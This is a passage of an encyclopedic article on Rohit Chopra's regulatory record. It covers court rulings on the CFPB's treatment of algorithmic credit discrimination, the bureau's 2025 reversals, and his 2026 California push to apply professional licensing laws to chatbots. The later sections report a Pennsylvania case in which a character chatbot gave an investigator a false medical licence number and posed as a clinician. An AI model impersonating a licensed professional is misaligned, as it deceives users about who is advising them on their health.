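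Barker ruled for the business groups on September 8, 2023. He had to rule against the bureau on its funding, because the appeals court above him had already held that funding unconstitutional in another case, and the bureau conceded the point. Since the Supreme Court was about to review the funding question, he also ruled that Congress had not given the bureau the power it claimed. The Supreme Court upheld the funding in May 2024, but his ruling on the bureau's power remained in place, as an analysis on Mondaq had predicted.

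Barker applied the major questions doctrine to the question of the bureau's power. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear words from Congress to claim authority over a matter of great economic and political importance. He thought this was such a matter because companies were spending millions of dollars a year to comply and because the bureau's reading could override states' choices about which groups to protect. He also noted that Congress rarely allows disparate impact claims and limits them when it does.

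Barker found no clear words in the Dodd-Frank Act establishing that unfairness covers discrimination. Under one passage, the bureau is to protect consumers from unfair, deceptive or abusive practices "and from discrimination", which suggested to him that Congress saw discrimination as separate from those practices. The definition of unfairness mentions neither discrimination nor any protected group. Barker granted that the bureau's argument had "a certain appeal", because the definition, read on its own, is broad enough to cover discrimination.

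The point about "and" is not conclusive, since two items in a list can overlap. The missing definitions are a more serious problem for the bureau. The unfairness test weighs the injury against benefits to consumers or competition. If it were applied literally, a bank that turned customers away because of their race could argue that the benefits outweighed the injury, a defence that civil rights laws do not offer. Congress was probably thinking of other kinds of harm when it wrote the test.

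Barker cancelled the manual update and barred the bureau from acting on it against the business groups' members. The bureau could still enforce the ban on credit discrimination, including when a model made the decision, and pursue practices that were unfair for other reasons. The bureau appealed in November 2023. In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the update an "unprecedented expansion" of the bureau's authority. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2024), a liberal legal group, responded that the major questions doctrine applies only in extraordinary cases and that a change to an examination manual was far from one.

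### Guidance and existing law

The business groups' complaint about public comment was part of a wider criticism that Chopra made policy through guidance. An agency that wants to create binding duties must normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them, which can take years. Chopra often used circulars, advisory opinions and the manual instead. These did not formally bind anyone outside the government, as the bureau stated in a notice attached to its 2023 circular, but a bank can hardly ignore the interpretation of the law that its examiners will apply.

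Barker partly agreed with the industry. The bureau had asked him to dismiss the case, arguing that the manual determined nobody's rights or duties. He refused, finding that the manual committed the bureau's staff to a new legal position and that companies were already paying to comply. He did not decide whether the bureau should have invited comments.

Chopra said he was applying laws that already covered automated systems. He made this case in April 2023 with the heads of the FTC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division. In their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, which created no new duties, they warned that these systems can reproduce bias in the data behind them and promised to enforce existing law against companies that used them.

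His answer is convincing for refusals of credit. Regulation B already required lenders to give the factors they had actually used, rather than tick the closest reason on the form. The circulars mostly applied those requirements to new technology, and a lender that disagreed could still argue its case in court. His answer is much weaker for the examination manual, because the bureau had enforced the ban on unfair practices for more than ten years before it announced that the ban covered discrimination.

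Guidance is also easy to withdraw. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, three months after Chopra's removal, but the withdrawal did not repeal a lender's duty to give specific reasons.

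## Removal, reversals in Washington and the California post, 2025 to 2026

President Trump fired Chopra on February 1, 2025, twelve days into his second term. Chopra had more than a year and a half left in his five-year term as CFPB director. When Congress created the bureau, it allowed a president to remove the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2020, the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in Seila Law v. CFPB, which let presidents remove the director without cause. The Court objected that the restriction left broad executive power with a single official whom the president could not control. President Biden relied on the ruling in January 2021 when he asked Trump's appointee, Kathy Kraninger, to resign.

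Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ran the bureau for a few days before Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over as acting director. Sweet (2026) wrote in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* that the bureau was largely inoperable under Vought and that much of its recent activity was aimed at undoing its earlier work. In June 2026 Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who had been the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. Vought's term ended on August 1, and the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, became acting director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*).

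A Senate committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 in September. According to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026), Democrats objected that he was too close to the industry, and the administration had paused its plan to fire most of the staff so he could decide whether to proceed. The full Senate had still not confirmed him in December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had sued over Chopra's examination manual, urged it to act (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

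### What happened to the bureau's measures

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, including the 2022 circular on credit decisions made by complex models. It argued, as business groups had during Chopra's term, that some of the documents had imposed burdens on companies without public comment. It intended to issue new guidance only when it was necessary and would make compliance easier.

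Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not from the circular. Applicants can sue under the Act, and states can also act against lenders. In December 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an alert warning lenders that credit discrimination remained illegal. He also pointed to risks in their adverse action practices, according to Cooley's *AG Watch California Fills Federal Consumer Protection Void* (2026).

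Faulty explanations are hard to detect because an applicant sees only the notice and cannot tell whether the reason it gives is the real one. CFPB examiners could inspect a lender's systems, as they had for the January 2025 report. If the bureau examines fewer lenders, it will find fewer faulty explanations, even though lenders still have the same duty to give accurate reasons.

The bureau also dropped the data broker proposal in May 2025, saying a new rule was not necessary or appropriate at the time. The proposal had never taken effect, so dropping it did not change brokers' liability. The Fair Credit Reporting Act still applies to any broker that meets its definition of a consumer reporting company, but regulators and courts will have to decide case by case which brokers meet it.

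The home valuation rule is harder to undo, because a new CFPB director cannot cancel a binding joint rule with a notice. The six agencies would have to propose a repeal, respond to comments and explain how they would still meet Congress's requirements. They would have the most freedom over the discrimination standard, which Congress did not list among the required standards.

In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allowed, arguing that the theory pushes businesses to take race into account to avoid lawsuits. That November the bureau set out to remove it from Regulation B. The bureau reasoned that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and does not mention the effects of a neutral rule. Defenders of the theory rely on the law's legislative history from the 1970s, which Regulation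 B had long cited as support for an effects test.

The dispute matters for machine learning because a model can pick up a proxy for race without anyone intending it. Under disparate impact, the lender has to justify using the proxy. Without disparate impact, someone has to prove that the lender treated applicants differently because of race, even though people at the company may not have known what the model had learned. Intentional discrimination remains illegal either way, and a change to Regulation B does not alter state law.

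Barker had already cancelled the update to the examination manual, and the chatbot study was never binding. Chopra's larger rules fared badly too. A federal court threw out the cut in credit card late fees before it took effect, as Gibson Dunn's *Rohit Chopra Outlines Enforcement Priorities* (2026) recounted. Congress repealed the overdraft rule, and the bureau reopened the rule on open banking.

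### From Washington to Sacramento

In his last month at the bureau, Chopra encouraged states to do more, publishing a report on how they could strengthen their consumer protection laws and an article with Seth Frotman on state enforcement. He became a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School later in 2025. That December, the policy arm of the Democratic Attorneys General Association announced that he would lead a working group on consumer protection and affordability. The group had no enforcement powers, though attorneys general do. Regulatory Oversight's *Governor Newsom Appoints Rohit Chopra to Lead State Consumer Agency* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether he would continue this work in his next job.

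Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Chopra Secretary of the Business and Consumer Services Agency (BCSA) on May 12, 2026. The post requires state Senate confirmation, according to the California Governor's Office, but state law allows an appointee to start before the vote. Chopra took office on July 1, the day the agency opened.

Newsom had created the agency by bringing existing departments together in a reorganisation of the state government. The largest is the Department of Consumer Affairs, whose boards license doctors, psychologists and many other professionals. The Department of Financial Protection and Innovation regulates banks, credit unions and other financial companies. Other departments cover real estate, alcohol, cannabis and horse racing, and two panels hear appeals in alcohol and cannabis cases. The agency's *About the Business and Consumer Services Agency* describes all of them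 as bodies established by the Legislature.

The departments' powers also come from the Legislature. As Gibson Dunn explained, the departments bring enforcement actions, and the financial department does so under state laws on consumer finance, lending and digital assets. Moving that department to a new agency did not expand its powers under those laws. Chopra can set common priorities for the departments and direct their inspections towards the riskiest companies, but he must rely on them or the attorney general to take a company to court.

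At first he relied mostly on public pressure. In July the agency urged the FTC to reject the social media company X's request to end a data security order. It also warned mortgage companies against withholding insurance money from people rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires, and Chopra asked the public for tips about dishonest pricing and undisclosed kickbacks.

### Licences for people and for software

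On August 31, Chopra (2026) set out the agency's plans for AI in *Ensuring New Technologies Benefit All Californians*. He promised to investigate how businesses use new technologies, and observed that people increasingly have to deal with chatbots in everyday life. The agency would examine whether some uses break the bans on practising medicine or other professions without a licence. If a person needs a licence to provide a service, a company whose software provides the same service may also need a licence or a licensed professional.

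Licensed professionals who use AI raise a simpler issue, because a regulator already has power over them. In March 2026, the California Department of Real Estate told estate agents in *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* that their existing duties applied when they used AI. A dentist who relies on software to read an X-ray is still responsible for the treatment. Chopra's argument is new mainly for services that companies offer directly to the public without a licensed professional.

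Suppose someone asks a chatbot what can cause chest pain. If it lists causes and advises calling an ambulance if certain symptoms appear, it is giving general information, which an encyclopedia can print without a licence. The person then enters their age, medicines and test results, and the chatbot answers that they have acid reflux, recommends a drug and a dose, and tells them not to go to hospital. This second answer looks much more like medical practice. An unlicensed human who gave it could face charges, because California's Medical Practice Act makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a person's condition without a licence.

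Many real conversations are more personal than an encyclopedia entry but stop short of a firm diagnosis. For example, a chatbot might rank possible causes by how well they match the person's symptoms, then recommend seeing a doctor. A disclaimer that the chatbot "is not a doctor" helps prevent deception, but it would not be enough if the chatbot then diagnosed an illness.

A licensing board cannot prosecute a program, so it would have to show that the company was practising medicine by offering the program. The company might respond that it supplied a tool, that the customer made the decision, and that advice given in words is speech protected by the First Amendment. The tool defence gets weaker the more the product resembles a consultation, because the company could hardly have used that defence if it had hired unlicensed people to type the same answers.

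### Posing as a clinician

California has a clearer law for chatbots presented as licensed professionals. *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in effect since January 1, 2026, applies existing bans on the false use of professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers how a system is advertised and what it does in use, and forbids any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can seek a court order to stop it.

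AB 489 prohibits a chatbot from introducing itself as "Dr. Lee, a licensed psychiatrist," even if its advice is excellent. The law probably does not cover a chatbot that says it is software and then diagnoses strep throat, because it does not change the definition of medical practice. To act against the second chatbot, the board would have to rely on the older ban on unlicensed practice and on Chopra's argument.

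The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* reads the new law broadly, treating an AI system's claim to be a licensed person as unlicensed practice. It lists warning letters, citations and formal discipline among the board's responses. Formal discipline works only against licence holders, and most technology companies don't hold a licence. Boards can still order an unlicensed advertiser of professional services to correct the violation, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

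The California Senate's *Mental health professionals* (2026), a committee analysis from April, describes a bill that would go further. It would ban anyone from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists could still use AI for limited support. The bill regulates the service itself, so disclosing that a chatbot is a machine would not exempt it. The bill's sponsor evidently thought existing law left room for doubt, which counts against the view that older licensing laws already settle the issue.

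Pennsylvania has gone to court over a similar question. It accused Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, of the unlicensed practice of medicine. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) called the enforcement action the first of its kind. One chatbot gave an investigator a false medical licence number and offered a mental health assessment, according to MGM Law's *Curb Your AI*. The false number gives the state a strong case but makes it a poor test of Chopra's argument, because a court could rule against the company for the impersonation without deciding whether a chatbot that doesn't pose as a licensed professional can practise medicine.

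On November 16, at an event in New York, Chopra went further than he had in August, saying the agency was considering court action against companies that break state rules. "There is no AI exception," he said of licensing requirements in fields such as medicine and banking. EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report, noted that Reuters named no company or specific violation. Chopra also worried that AI companies could gather people's data and use it harmfully, and questioned whether federal regulators would enforce the law.

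California Attorney General Bonta had sued OpenAI the day before, in a case that did not concern licensing. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

### Business critics and federal preemption

Some of the criticism is about Chopra himself. In the mortgage trade press, Sexton's *What Rohit Chopra's return to regulation means for California mortgage brokers* (2026) relayed the complaint that he would rather rewrite the rules than apply them impartially. The Issues & Insights editorial *There's A New Consumer Sheriff In California* (2026) predicted that he would "bully companies" in a state that was already losing them. It also argued that the CFPB's long and complicated rules had raised costs for banks, which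 passed them on to customers. Neither criticism shows that the licensing argument is wrong, though a company facing an unclear rule may well withdraw a useful product to be safe.

A doctor gets a licence by completing medical training and passing exams, but a chatbot has no equivalent route. Enforcing the licensing rule against chatbots therefore amounts to a ban unless the company puts a licensed person in charge. Licensing protects patients from bad advice, but some people who use chatbots can't afford a doctor and might otherwise get no advice at all. Chopra's August post offered no evidence about how often these systems cause harm or how often they help, which the boards would need to judge whether a ban leaves patients better off.

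Companies may also argue that federal law preempts (overrides) the state's. In December 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The Federal Communications Commission asked whether state limits on AI obstruct telecommunications services. Bonta and other attorneys general replied that the commission has no authority over information services such as AI, so it cannot preempt state laws on them, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

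A general licensing law is harder to attack than a law written for AI. The Medical Practice Act is much older than chatbots and applies to anyone who diagnoses patients, so an attack on "AI laws" might affect AB 489 but not the Act. Cooley's *AI Chatbots Medical Claims Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), however, raised the possibility that a chatbot which diagnoses or treats people is a medical device under federal law. The Food and Drug Administration would then have authority over it, and for devices that pass the agency's strictest review, federal law blocks state requirements that differ from the federal ones. A company that won such approval could argue that California may not also require a licence. California would answer that it was regulating the practice of medicine, traditionally the states' job, and not the design of a device.
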